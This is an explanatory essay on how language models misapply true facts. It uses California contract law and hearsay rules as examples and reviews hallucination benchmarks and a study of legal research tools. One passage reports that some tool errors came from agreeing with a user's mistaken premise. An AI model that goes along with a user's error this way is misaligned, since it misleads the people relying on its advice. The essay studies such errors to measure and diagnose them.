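# Correct facts misapplied: how language models reach wrong conclusions from true premises

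## False facts and the faulty use of true facts

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. People ask these models legal, medical and mathematical questions, and some of the answers are wrong. A familiar cause is a false statement, such as a reference to a court case that never took place. But an answer can also be wrong when every fact in it is true, because those facts do not support its conclusion. Checking each fact will expose the invented case but can miss the unsupported conclusion.

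### Premises, validity and soundness

Logicians distinguish false premises from faulty reasoning. An argument consists of statements called premises and a conclusion drawn from them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. A sound argument is valid and has only true premises.

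Validity therefore concerns only the link between premises and conclusion. The same article gives a valid argument with two absurd premises: if all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, then all toasters are time-travel devices. Another of its examples, written during John Paul II's lifetime, is that every pope lives at the Vatican and John Paul II lives there, so he is a pope. Both premises and the conclusion were true, but the argument is invalid because the premises could also be true if he were a gardener living there.

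An invalid argument can have a true conclusion. *Philosophy 112*, a set of logic course notes, gives this example of "bad reasoning from good information": some ducks are birds, no birds are mammals, so no ducks are mammals. A grader who checks only the conclusion would mark it correct.

Much good reasoning in law and medicine is not meant to be strictly valid. A doctor who infers pneumonia from a fever, a cough and a shadow on an X-ray has good evidence but could still be wrong. Misapplication is therefore a broader term than invalidity. It means drawing a conclusion that true, correctly reported facts do not support, whether the facts were meant to prove the conclusion or only to make it likely.

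### Where a model's premises come from

Some of a model's premises come from the user, who may mention an age or a symptom. Others come from parametric knowledge, which is what the model can recall from training without looking anything up. (The parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts.) The rest come from retrieval, in which software fetches documents from a database or a web search and adds them to the model's input.

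A false premise can come from a mistaken user, from training that left the model with outdated information or none, or from a search that returned the wrong document. The model may also misreport the right document. Even when all the premises are correct, the model can still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

### One wrong answer reached in three ways

A rule of contract law shows the difference. LibreTexts' *Capacity*, a textbook chapter, explains that a void contract never had legal effect, so neither side can enforce it. A voidable contract is valid and enforceable unless the protected party chooses to disaffirm it, which means to cancel it. The other party has no such choice. A minor's contract is usually voidable. In California, as the Ninth Circuit's *V.R. v. Roblox Corporation* (2023) summarizes the law, minors may generally make contracts as adults do, but they can disaffirm them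 before adulthood or within a reasonable time afterwards, and then they get their money back. (The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court whose territory includes California.)

Suppose that a sixteen-year-old in California buys a laptop from a shop and asks a chatbot about her legal position. The contract is valid until she cancels it, but the chatbot tells her that it is automatically void. It could have reached this answer in any of three ways.

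**Fabrication.** The model invents a California Supreme Court decision declaring all minors' contracts void from the start, and gives it a name, a year and a page number. It then concludes that this contract is void. The argument is valid because the conclusion follows from the premise, but unsound because the premise is false.

**Misreported source.** The model cites a real case, the Ninth Circuit's *C.M.D. v. Facebook, Inc.* (2015), for the same proposition. A group of minors had accepted Facebook's terms of service, which allowed the company to use their names and likenesses in advertisements. They argued that their consent was void from the start or, failing that, that they had disaffirmed it. The court rejected both arguments, so the case does not show that minors' contracts are automatically void. The Latin phrase for "void from the start" appears in the opinion as part of what the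 minors alleged, so a hurried reader who searched for it might think the citation was accurate.

In a case of misapplication, the model cites California's *Family Code Section 6700-6701* (2010) and correctly reports that a minor may generally contract in the same manner as an adult, subject to a power to disaffirm, or cancel, the contract. It also correctly reports that the buyer is sixteen. It then concludes that her contract is automatically void. That doesn't follow from these facts, because a contract that the buyer has the power to cancel stands until she cancels it.

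Misreporting a source is logically the same kind of error as fabricating one, because in both cases the conclusion rests on a false premise. They need separate names because they are detected in different ways. Searching for the case name exposes a fabricated case, while finding a misreported one requires reading what the court decided. Neither check reveals a misapplied statute, because the statute exists and contains what the model attributes to it.

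People made the misreporting error about this rule long before language models existed. Page's *Voidable Contracts*, part of an old treatise on contract law, quotes a Texas court's observation that many legal writers called minors' contracts void but cited cases that did not support them. The court also explained that if a minor's promise were void, it could not count as something given in exchange for the adult's promise, so the adult's promise would not be binding either. In the laptop example, a buyer who believed the chatbot might think she could not hold the shop to its side of the bargain, even though the rule exists to protect her.

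### What "hallucination" covers

Researchers usually study wrong answers from language models under the name hallucination, a term with no settled scope. It comes from pathology and psychology, where it means perceiving something that is absent in reality, according to *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023). Researchers in automatic text generation adopted it for output that was nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. They called a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicted the source, and extrinsic if it could not be verified from the source. This division suits programs that summarize documents better than it suits chatbots, since many questions to a chatbot come with no document.

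Huang and colleagues therefore proposed a different split. Factuality hallucinations conflict with real-world facts or cannot be verified against them. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's instructions, from the supplied context, or from the rest of the model's own answer. Under faithfulness they place logical inconsistency, and their example is a short piece of algebra. Asked to solve 2x + 3 = 11, a model correctly reaches 2x = 8, divides by 2, and gets x = 3. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, keep this arrangement. Their example of logical inconsistency is a model that gives 50 as the value of 5 + 5 × 5. (The answer is 30; adding before multiplying gives 50.)

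*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) excludes reasoning errors from its definition of hallucination. The paper presents a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions for comparing models, and counts an output as a hallucination if neither the model's parametric knowledge nor the documents in front of it support the output. It argues that reasoning errors depend on different capabilities and that researchers should evaluate them separately. Its example of a reasoning error is 1 + 1 = 3, whereas another paper uses a wrong sum as its standard example of a hallucination.

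HalluHard's definition of hallucination covers misreported sources. HalluHard describes a model that correctly cited SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, but said it covered time-sensitive knowledge. SimpleQA's creators wanted answers that would not change over time. Fan and colleagues judge separately whether the reference is correct and whether it supports the claim, and they count the claim as a hallucination if it fails either check.

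By contrast, *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark, counts reasoning errors as one of four kinds of hallucination, alongside wrong knowledge, missing knowledge and failure to follow instructions. It defines a reasoning error as a case where the model has the necessary facts but fails to combine them, which is close to misapplication. The two papers also disagree about a third benchmark, *HalluLens* (2025). Fan and colleagues write that their definition matches the one in *HalluLens*, which separates hallucination from factuality, while Wu and colleagues list *HalluLens* among the benchmarks that test for reasoning errors.

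"Logical inconsistency", as the surveys use the term, differs from misapplication. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey that classes logical inconsistency separately from factuality and faithfulness, defines it as a response that contains contradictory propositions. The argument about ducks fails to prove its conclusion but contains no contradiction. Conversely, a summary can give two different birth years for the same person without any faulty inference. Cossio (2025) gives that example in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* and reports that logical inconsistencies make up 19% of identified hallucination cases. That figure is a poor guide to how common misapplication is, because the category includes both mistaken calculations and statements that merely contradict each other. Cossio acknowledges that existing classifications overlap and that the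 lack of a unified framework makes hallucination rates hard to compare.

Defining hallucination by lack of support also excludes some false statements. Suppose a model's training data included the legal writers the Texas court complained about, and the model repeated that minors' contracts are void. The statement would be false, but the training data would support it. Fan and colleagues treat stale or skewed training data as a separate problem from hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) explains that judging factuality requires an outside authority on what is true, while judging hallucination in the narrower sense requires only comparing the response with the evidence the model should have used.

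The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prefers the word "confabulation". Its 2024 risk profile for generative AI, *NIST AI 600-1*, uses the term for the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. The term also covers outputs that diverge from the prompt or contradict earlier statements in the same context. NIST adds that outputs may include "confabulated logic or citations" that seem to justify an answer, and that models sometimes lay out logical steps toward a wrong answer. The definition is broad enough to include fabrication, misreported sources and misapplication, provided that the model stated the result with confidence. NIST notes in a footnote that some commenters objected to "hallucination" and "fabrication" because, in their view, both words attribute human characteristics to a machine.

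### When a condition is missing

The laptop example is clearer than most real cases because "voidable" and "void" are mutually exclusive and the mistake is obvious once pointed out. Most legal rules have conditions, and whether a condition is met is a factual question.

The rule about minors has several exceptions. California does not let a minor make a contract about real property (land and buildings) or about personal property outside the minor's immediate possession or control. Under Family Code section 6712, a minor cannot cite age to cancel a contract to pay the reasonable value of things necessary for support, if the seller has actually supplied them and the minor was not in the care of a parent or guardian able to provide.

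A seventeen-year-old who lives alone, with no parent able to support her, has bought a winter coat on credit at a fair price. She asks a model whether she can cancel, and it replies that she can, because she is seventeen and minors can usually cancel their contracts. This is bad advice if the coat counts as necessary for her support. The model may have been unable to recall the exception in section 6712, in which case it lacked a fact, or it may have been able to recall the exception but not applied it, in which case it misapplied what it had. The answer would read the same in both cases, so it is hard to tell which failure produced it.

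A single word can also change the type of error, even when the seventeen-year-old gets the same bad advice. If the model writes that minors can cancel *any* contract, the premise is false, but the conclusion follows from it. If it writes that they can *usually* cancel, the premise is true but doesn't fully support the conclusion.

More generally, any misapplication of a true fact can be turned into a false statement by adding a premise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the argument "Juan is a bachelor; therefore, he is not married", and reports that some logicians would read into it an unstated premise, that all bachelors are unmarried. Similarly, adding the premise "whatever is voidable is void" to the laptop misapplication makes the argument valid, with one false premise. The distinction between false facts and misapplied facts is therefore useful only if one decides beforehand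 which premises count. The natural choice is to count the premises that the model actually stated and to treat an unstated link as part of the inference. That settles the laptop case but not the coat case, where the explanation depends on what the model could recall, which can only be determined with evidence from outside the answer.

Sometimes everyone has a statute's wording right but disagrees about whether its condition is met, as in the Roblox case. A minor had bought Robux, the virtual currency of a video game platform, and argued that his purchases were void from the start. He said he held only a license that Roblox could revoke, so the property was not in his possession or control. If he had been right, "automatically void" would have been the correct answer for those purchases. The Ninth Circuit rejected his argument, partly because it would have largely prevented minors from buying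 software licenses.

The correct answer also depends on where the user lives. The Infants Relief Act 1874, as printed in the Irish Statute Book, made minors' contracts for goods other than necessaries "absolutely void". Under that Act, the chatbot's answer about the laptop could have been correct. A user who does not say where she lives has left out a premise, which the model has to ask for or assume.

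An answer can also be right for the wrong reason. If the sixteen-year-old in California had signed a contract to buy a house, the contract would be void because of the exception for real property. A model that reasoned "minors' contracts are voidable, so this one is void" would reach that true conclusion by the same faulty step as before.

### Several failures in one answer

One answer can also go wrong in more than one way. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* describes a model that is asked about Joe Biden's achievements as president and credits him with actions from Donald Trump's term. The survey classifies this response as a factual error, a logical inconsistency and a failure of faithfulness to the question. A legal answer could similarly combine an invented case, a misreported one and a faulty conclusion from a real statute in one paragraph.

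One kind of failure can lead to the other. In the algebra example from Huang and colleagues, the model went wrong when it divided 8 by 2 and got x = 3. If it had gone on to work out 10x, it would have got 30, a valid inference from the false premise it had just derived. A grader who gives the answer one label has to choose between the faulty step and the false statement it produced. Splitting the answer into atomic claims, single statements that can each be checked alone, does not fully solve this. The checker will find that x = 3 is false, but the verdict on that claim does not record that the equation just above it was correct and that the model had everything it needed.

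## How to tell which failure occurred

The answer about the winter coat contained nothing false. The buyer was seventeen, and minors can usually cancel their contracts. To find out why the advice was still bad, a reviewer can run five checks:

1. Check each premise that the model stated.
2. Check that each cited source says what the model attributes to it.
3. Ask the model for the missing fact on its own.
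4. Repeat the original question with every necessary fact supplied.
5. Check whether the premises support the conclusion.

The third and fourth checks require access to the model that gave the answer. The others require only the answer, the sources and some knowledge of the subject.

### Premises and sources

An answer that starts from a false premise may also contain faulty reasoning. In *Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on questions built from Wikipedia facts and sorted the wrong answers into wrong knowledge and wrong inference. They reported an overlap of 7.9% to 21.1% between the two categories. A reviewer who stops at the first false statement would miss the wrong inference in those answers.

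The reviewer checks whether each source exists, then reads it to see whether the model reported it accurately. If the sources are real and accurately reported but the conclusion is still wrong, the model either left out a fact it needed or reasoned badly from the facts it had. The coat answer cites no source and both its premises are true, so its error is one of these two.

The premises a model states may not be the ones that produced its answer. Wu and colleagues caution that a model's step-by-step explanation can look plausible without reflecting the information it relied on. Showing that the written argument is bad therefore doesn't prove that the model reached its conclusion that way.

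### Asking for the fact on its own

In the coat case, a reviewer can open a new conversation and ask the model about the exception for things necessary for support. If the model cannot state the exception, it probably lacked the fact. If it can, the fact was available and the model failed to use it.

*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes an automated version of this check. A stronger model finds the faulty step in a wrong answer and labels it either a conflict with the context or a factual error. If the error is factual, the stronger model rewrites the fact as a separate question for the original model to answer. If the original model gets it wrong again, the error counts as a knowledge gap, and if it gets it right, it made the error only in the context of the longer problem. The paper reports that knowledge gaps become less frequent as models improve. The coat answer doesn't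 clearly fit either label, because it neither states a false fact nor contradicts anything the buyer said.

One wrong reply is weak evidence that a model lacks a fact, because the model may answer correctly when the question is reworded. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls an error a "semantic illusion" if an equivalent phrasing corrects it, and a "confabulation" if it recurs under every phrasing. (NIST uses "confabulation" much more broadly.) To show that the knowledge was accessible, a tester may change the wording, the instructions or the settings that control randomness, but may not add hints or context.

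That condition is hard to meet in the coat case. The question "Can a minor cancel a contract for necessaries?" introduces a concept that the buyer never mentioned. A correct reply shows that the model can recall the exception when someone names it, but not that it could have raised the exception unprompted. Asking for all the exceptions to the rule reveals less, but it still tells the model that exceptions exist. Trivia questions mostly avoid this problem because the original question already asks for the fact.

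### Wrong answers despite the knowledge

*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) studies this check in detail using trivia questions. It labels a wrong answer HK- if the model lacks the knowledge to answer correctly, and HK+ if the model has that knowledge. It tests three small models with public weights: Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

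The researchers tested a model's knowledge by having it generate six short answers to each question, one by always taking the most likely next word and five with some randomness. If all six contained the correct answer, they counted the answer as known. If none did, they labelled the question HK-. They excluded questions with a mix of correct and incorrect answers, so their results cover only questions the model got right every time or never.

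They then asked the known questions again with altered prompts. The mildest was an instruction to be factual and precise. Another was a story, with spelling mistakes, about a student who only needed to pass a test. The harshest put three questions with wrong answers before the real question. The models got 4% to 24% of the known questions wrong, depending on the model, prompt and question set. Even with the mildest prompt, they got 4% to 12% wrong. For example, Gemma had correctly answered "pentahedron" when asked for the term for a solid with five flat faces, but under the mildest prompt it answered "pentagon".

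The pentagon answer is an HK+ error but not an invalid inference, because it contains no argument. The model made a false statement although it could give the correct answer under another prompt. Similarly, Llama named the Arctic fox instead of the polar bear as Greenland's national animal. If it had then concluded that the national animal was not a bear, the inference would have been valid but the premise false. An HK+ failure can also contribute to a misapplication. If the model could recall the exception for necessaries but left it out, the remaining premises do not support its advice about the coat.

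Separating the two types helped predict which errors a better prompt could fix. Adding an instruction to be factual and precise "regardless of any issues in the text" corrected between 9% and 51% of HK+ errors, but no more than 3.2% of HK- errors. This difference makes sense because an instruction cannot supply a fact that the model lacks. But part of it may come from how the researchers selected the questions. HK+ questions were those where changing the prompt had turned a right answer into a wrong one, so changing it again could be expected to turn some of them back.

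Simhi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity to sort answers into correct, wrong despite knowing the fact (HK+), and wrong from not knowing it (HK-). The classifier was right about half the time for the milder prompts and 60% to 70% of the time for the harshest, compared with 33% for random guessing. The internal activity therefore carries some information about the type of error, but not enough to diagnose a single answer with confidence.

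In a second experiment, the researchers trained detectors to tell HK+ errors from correct answers. Detectors trained on the tested model's own errors did better than detectors trained on a generic set of plausible wrong answers. The improvement may not come from separating HK+ from HK-, because the two training sets also differed in whose errors they contained. That difference matters because models shared few HK+ errors. For pairs of models, on questions both knew, the overlap was only 0.1 to 0.36, on a scale where 1 means identical sets.

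### Supplying every fact

The fourth check is a facts-supplied test, in which the reviewer repeats the question about the coat and includes the general rule, the exception and the buyer's circumstances. The prompt then contains everything the model needs, so missing knowledge can't explain a wrong answer. The third and fourth checks together have four possible results.

| Recalls the exception when asked separately | Answers correctly when the exception is supplied | Most likely explanation |
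|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model had the fact but did not use it |
| Yes | No | Faulty inference |
| No | Yes | Missing knowledge |
| No | No | Missing knowledge and faulty inference |

The first row is the hardest to interpret because a reviewer who supplies the exception also reveals that it matters. Noticing that a winter coat might count as a necessary is part of legal reasoning, and the model no longer has to do this on its own. A reviewer can reduce this problem by placing the exception among several irrelevant provisions.

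A wrong answer in the second or fourth row might also come from misreading the supplied text. Asking the model to restate the rule before applying it helps exclude this cause. Since a model can give different answers to the same prompt, the reviewer should run both versions of the question several times.

### What PRISM's reasoning score measures

Wu and colleagues built PRISM to separate types of error by controlling what each question tests. It has 9,448 items in 65 tasks, and they ran it on 24 models. Knowledge-error items test whether a model has stored false or outdated facts in its parameters. Knowledge-missing items ask about things the model should not know, such as invented entities, private information and recent events, and the correct response is often to admit not knowing. Reasoning items are meant to contain their own premises. Instruction-following items test explicit constraints,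 such as a length limit.

PRISM started with 33,334 candidate items. AI agents found supporting evidence, assigned each item to a type and scored its quality, and then human experts from a pool of 80 selected the final set. Because the type is assigned to the question, PRISM counts a reasoning error even when a model gets a reasoning item wrong because it misread a sentence.

Reasoning had the highest error rate of the four types for 23 of the 24 models. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did worse on knowledge errors. For GPT-5.2, the rates were 24.7% for reasoning, 17.8% for knowledge errors, 15.4% for instruction following and 5.6% for missing knowledge. The reasoning set covers much more than misapplication, so these rates don't show that models misapply facts more often than they get them wrong.

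Only one of its four classes, "logical fallacy", covers invalid conclusions from good premises, and it contains 636 of the 2,995 reasoning items (21%). In another 1,117 items, the model must summarize or simplify a text or extract information from a dialogue. The grader scores these by the proportion of claims that the text does not support, so they mostly test whether the model reports a source accurately. The 233 coding items give equal weight to correctness, completeness, efficiency and readability, so a correct but slow program loses marks.

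The 559 mathematics items come closer to testing reasoning, but a model can also fail them because it makes an arithmetic error or cannot recall a theorem. Reviewers were told to assume that the model had any background knowledge an item required. PRISM does not check this assumption by asking for the knowledge separately.

PRISM's reasoning error rate is the plain average of ten tasks, and mathematics and coding account for more than half of GPT-5.2's rate. The scores for individual tasks allow a rough correction. Averaging only the three logical-fallacy tasks lowers GPT-5.2's reasoning error rate from 24.7% to just under 15%, below its rate for knowledge errors. By this measure, reasoning has the highest error rate for 11 of the 24 models, down from 23. It no longer ranks first for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5.

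Even the narrower measure depends on how hard the questions are. With the same models, harder trivia would raise the knowledge-error rate, and easier logic puzzles would lower the reasoning-error rate. PRISM is therefore more useful for comparing two models on the same type of item than for deciding which type of error is most common. The newest models in the comparison date from late 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

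### Tests in artificial worlds

A simulated world gives researchers more control over the facts. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) uses simple grid-based games, chess positions and recorded command-line sessions. In the games and in chess, a program can compute the correct answer to every question. Some questions are about what is directly visible, while "causal" questions are about causes and consequences, such as which squares will still be passable after a flood spreads.

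In the grid games, GPT-5.5 was wrong on 0.4% of questions about what was visible and 25.3% of causal questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong on 3.7% and 20.1%, respectively. The gap suggests that models can read facts correctly and still draw the wrong conclusions, but the two kinds of question came from different game levels, so a model may have misread some of the scenes in the causal questions it failed.

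A model can also fail a causal question because it doesn't know the rules of the game. One level came in two versions, with and without a notice board that accurately stated the rules. Opus 4.6 was wrong 28.4% of the time without the board and 42.0% with it. Not knowing the rules is a poor explanation for the errors it made with the board. Liu and colleagues suggest that written rules can disrupt a model's reasoning even when they are accurate.

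In the chess results, OpenAI's o3-mini was wrong on 1.3% of questions about the current position, such as whether one piece could capture another, but on 39.0% of questions that required it to work out the position after one or two hypothetical moves. The first set already required knowledge of how the pieces move, so missing knowledge of those rules probably does not explain the difference. The model more likely had trouble keeping track of the changed position, although that is as much a failure to derive the new facts as a failure to apply a rule.

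The pattern was different in the command-line sessions, where GPT-5.5 was wrong on only 0.9% of causal questions but on 23.1% of questions that tested whether it could recognize that the evidence was insufficient. Extra reasoning raised the causal error rates of two Claude models in the grid games by about four to five percentage points, but cut GPT-5.4-mini's from 52% to 13% in chess. A model's reasoning error rate in one setting is therefore a poor guide to its rate in another.

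### Checking the inference

The last check is to accept the premises and ask whether they support the conclusion. Li and colleagues, for example, asked Claude 3.5 whether the original *Ben 10* cartoon series had aired between the first and third years after 2000. The model replied that the series ran from December 2005 to April 2008, and that this clearly fell within the period from 2001 to 2003. The dates and the period were both correct and were all the model needed to answer, so there is no reason to test what it could recall.

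The coat answer takes more judgment, because this buyer may be able to cancel even though the premises do not establish that she can. If she already owned three good winter coats, a court might decide that another was not necessary for her support. The advice would then be right, but the model would still have failed to check whether the coat was necessary.

Li and colleagues also automated the check with a tool called Drowzee. It breaks a model's explanation into entities, such as people and prizes, and the relations between them. It then compares both with a set of correct facts, and labels the answer as faulty inference if the relations differ too much or as wrong knowledge if the entities do. Using these labels, the researchers attributed about half of the wrong answers to faulty inference and 42% to wrong knowledge.

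The relation test can misclassify a false premise as bad reasoning. If a model writes that Haruki Murakami won the Nobel Prize, the author and the prize are real, but the relation between them is false. Drowzee could label this faulty inference even though the model has only stated something untrue. The share attributed to inference may therefore include ordinary factual errors.

### Labels that combine recall and application

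Human reviewers face a similar problem when their labels do not separate misremembering a fact from misapplying it. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts the errors in 1,236 long model-written solutions into 23 types. One type, "theorem error", covers the "incorrect recall or application" of theorems and scientific laws. A student who misremembers Pythagoras's theorem and one who uses it on a triangle without a right angle would get the same label.

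The broader categories make the two failures even harder to tell apart. Theorem errors count as knowledge errors, even when the model used a true theorem in the wrong place. False premises count as logical errors because incorrect assumptions fall under that category. In physics, chemistry and biology, the researchers attributed 17.3% of errors to knowledge and the same share to reasoning, but those figures don't show how often the models misapplied something they had recalled correctly.

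The same label can also mean different things in different studies. In PRISM, a knowledge error means the model has stored something false or outdated. *HalluScope* (2026), a study of models that interpret images, uses a scheme called MHALO, which defines a knowledge error as the incorrect application of outside knowledge and classifies it under reasoning. PRISM itself isn't entirely consistent, because one of its knowledge-error subtypes covers false answers given "despite possessing relevant knowledge", which is how Simhi and colleagues define HK+.

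Some definitions classify these errors differently. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) calls an output a hallucination only when it implies a false picture of the world, and treats a poor plan based on a basically correct picture as a separate kind of error. Under this definition, telling the buyer that she can cancel when she can't would be a hallucination, because it misstates her legal position. Advising her to stop paying for the coat might count as a planning error, even if the same faulty reasoning led to both.

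The review *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) describes more precise labels from *Mirages of Logic*, which separate errors in premises, operations, logic and conclusions. The review also proposes recording where an error began and which later steps reused it. In the algebra example from Huang and colleagues, that record would separate the faulty division from any later step that used its result.

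Precise labels help only if different people apply them the same way, and there is little evidence on whether they do. He et al. assigned three annotators to each solution, followed by two reviewers and a group who made spot checks. They measured consistency and required revisions when it was too low, but did not publish the figure. In the *Drowzee* paper, three authors independently categorized 100 wrong answers and then discussed them until they agreed. They do not report how often they agreed before the discussion.

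Wu and colleagues had five experts grade 100 of PRISM's coding items with the same instructions as GPT-4o, the automatic grader. The experts' average score differed from GPT-4o's by a mean of 0.07, so GPT-4o scored code much as the experts did. But this comparison doesn't measure whether two experts would agree that a particular wrong answer came from a missing fact or from a bad inference.

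## Law: real rules and cases that do not support the conclusion

Law students learn to argue in four steps: identify the issue, state the rule, apply it to the facts, and draw a conclusion. In the coat example, the chatbot's answer stated the rule without the exception for necessaries and did not address whether the coat was one.

An answer can go wrong at any of the four steps, but only some of the resulting errors are misapplications.

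### Where each step can fail

Several of the clearest examples come from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), which tested three commercial research tools that rely on retrieval: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research from Thomson Reuters.

A tool can misidentify the legal issue before it searches. One test question asked whether a court should dismiss a wrongful-death suit against an airline after a plane crash. The answer depends on negligence law, but Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. That material could be accurate and still not help answer the question.

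At the second step, the tool may choose a rule from the wrong statute, place or time. Asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, Lexis+ AI described a case about deadlines in the tax court. In another answer it treated a California decision known as *Arturo D.* as current law on searching a car for the driver's documents, and cited *People v. Lopez* in support. *Lopez* is the case that overruled *Arturo D.*

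A tool can also attribute to a court something that one of the parties said or did. Westlaw's tool reported that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognized players' full intellectual property rights in what they made in the online game Second Life. In fact, the court was only describing an announcement by the company that ran the game that it would recognize those rights.

The Second Life answer misreports its source. Overruled cases are harder to classify. If a model writes that a court adopted a rule in 2002 and concludes that the rule applies today, the premise may be true and the inference bad, whereas the premise is false if the model writes that the rule is still good law. To catch the first error, a reviewer has to read a later case, because the 2002 decision will not reveal it.

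The third step fails when the facts do not fit the rule in the way the model assumes. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Marla, who is on a two-year course in Denver. A person's domicile, or legal home, is where they live and intend to remain indefinitely, meaning without a definite plan to leave. Marla may stay in Denver to work if she likes the course, or may quit and look for work there if she doesn't. Many models answered that her domicile was still Montana because the course lasts only two years. The course does last two years, but Marla has no definite plan to leave Denver.

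Finally, a model can find the right legal sources and draw the wrong conclusion from them. Lexis+ AI stated that the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, had not settled what an employee who claims retaliation for taking medical leave must prove about causation. It cited *Lapham v. Walgreen Co.* for one standard and two other cases for another. All three cases are real, but they do not show that the question is open, because *Lapham* is the most recent controlling decision and the other two are older rulings from lower courts. Of the 20 errors that Magesh and colleagues describe in their tables, this is among the closest to misapplication.

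### A hearsay question with a missed exception

HalluHard, the benchmark from Fan and colleagues, includes a question whose answer depends on a legal exception. The night before a crime, the defendant said that he was going to visit his mother, who lived far away. The question is whether the court should let a defence witness repeat the remark at trial as evidence that he was somewhere else.

Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial and offered by a party to prove what the statement asserts. Rule 802 makes hearsay inadmissible unless a federal statute or another rule allows it. A model might therefore conclude that the court should exclude the defendant's remark, reasoning from three true premises: he spoke outside the trial, the defence is offering his words to show he really was going away, and hearsay is generally inadmissible.

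The conclusion is wrong because Rule 803(3) makes an exception to the rule against hearsay for a statement of the speaker's "then-existing state of mind (such as motive, intent, or plan)". The defendant was describing a plan he had at that moment, so the hearsay rule does not exclude his remark. The jury may infer that he carried out the plan, although it doesn't have to believe him.

The exception in Rule 803(3) generally does not cover a statement of memory or belief offered to prove the fact remembered. If the defendant had said the day after the crime that he had been at his mother's the night before, the rule would not help him. A model that recalls the exception can still misapply it if it overlooks the tense of the remark.

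A model can also reach the right answer through the wrong provision. The rules do not treat a party's own statement as hearsay when the opposing side offers it. A model that relied on this provision would correctly say that the remark is admissible, but the provision does not apply because the defendant is offering his own words.

Ask Practical Law AI made a different kind of mistake by misstating a neighbouring exception, the one for dying declarations. It described the exception as commonly used in homicide prosecutions but applicable in theory to any case. Rule 804(b)(2) restricts it to homicide prosecutions and civil cases, so anyone who reads the rule will find the error. Reading Rule 802 would not settle the question about the defendant's mother, because its "unless" shows only that exceptions exist, and the reader has to look elsewhere for the one that applies.

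### How often commercial research tools went wrong

Magesh and colleagues tested vendors' advertising claims, such as LexisNexis's promise of "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not choose questions based on the results. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice papers. Seventy depended on jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers put the questions to the three tools between March and May 2024, and to GPT-4 without retrieval for comparison.

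The researchers graded the answers by hand. An answer was incorrect if it contained any false information, and misgrounded if its information was correct but a cited source did not support it. Their example of a misgrounded answer correctly states that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. Both incorrect and misgrounded answers counted as hallucinations. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

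| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 8% | 43% |

AI for Lawyers' *Trust But Verify* lists figures for three legal AI tools and GPT-4. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, partly because they gave more incomplete answers. Excluding incomplete answers, the hallucination rate is about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw, 46% for Ask Practical Law AI and 47% for GPT-4. By this measure, only Lexis+ AI was clearly better than a general chatbot with no legal database.

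Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for researching statutes and cases, according to Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*. The tool searches only practice guides written by the company's own lawyers, which helps explain why it left so many questions unanswered. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports that the company at first refused the researchers access to its Westlaw tool, then granted it after they published their first results. The Westlaw tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. An answer failed if it contained one false statement, so longer answers had more chances to fail.

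The grading does not isolate misapplication, because a wrong conclusion drawn from true rules counts as incorrect, just as an invented statute does. An answer that states only the general rule and omits an exception could even count as correct, because the researchers accepted partial answers that contained nothing false. Misreported sources are also split between the two headings. The researchers judged citations only in answers that were otherwise correct, so an answer that misstated the law and also misreported a case was graded incorrect.

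They also analyzed the causes, and judged that reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers, 49% of Ask Practical Law AI's and 28% of Lexis+ AI's. The most common cause for Lexis+ AI was poor retrieval, at 47%, followed by legal authority that did not apply to the question, at 38%. Agreeing with a user's mistake contributed to 6% or less for every tool. The percentages overlap because an answer could have several causes.

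The 61% covers elementary errors "of reasoning and fact", so it is not a rate of misapplication. The example given for the category is the Second Life answer, in which the model misread a passage. The researchers also partly guessed at the causes, because they could see which documents a tool had retrieved but not which passages the model received. The overall grades have firmer support. A fourth person separately regraded 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grade on 85% of them.

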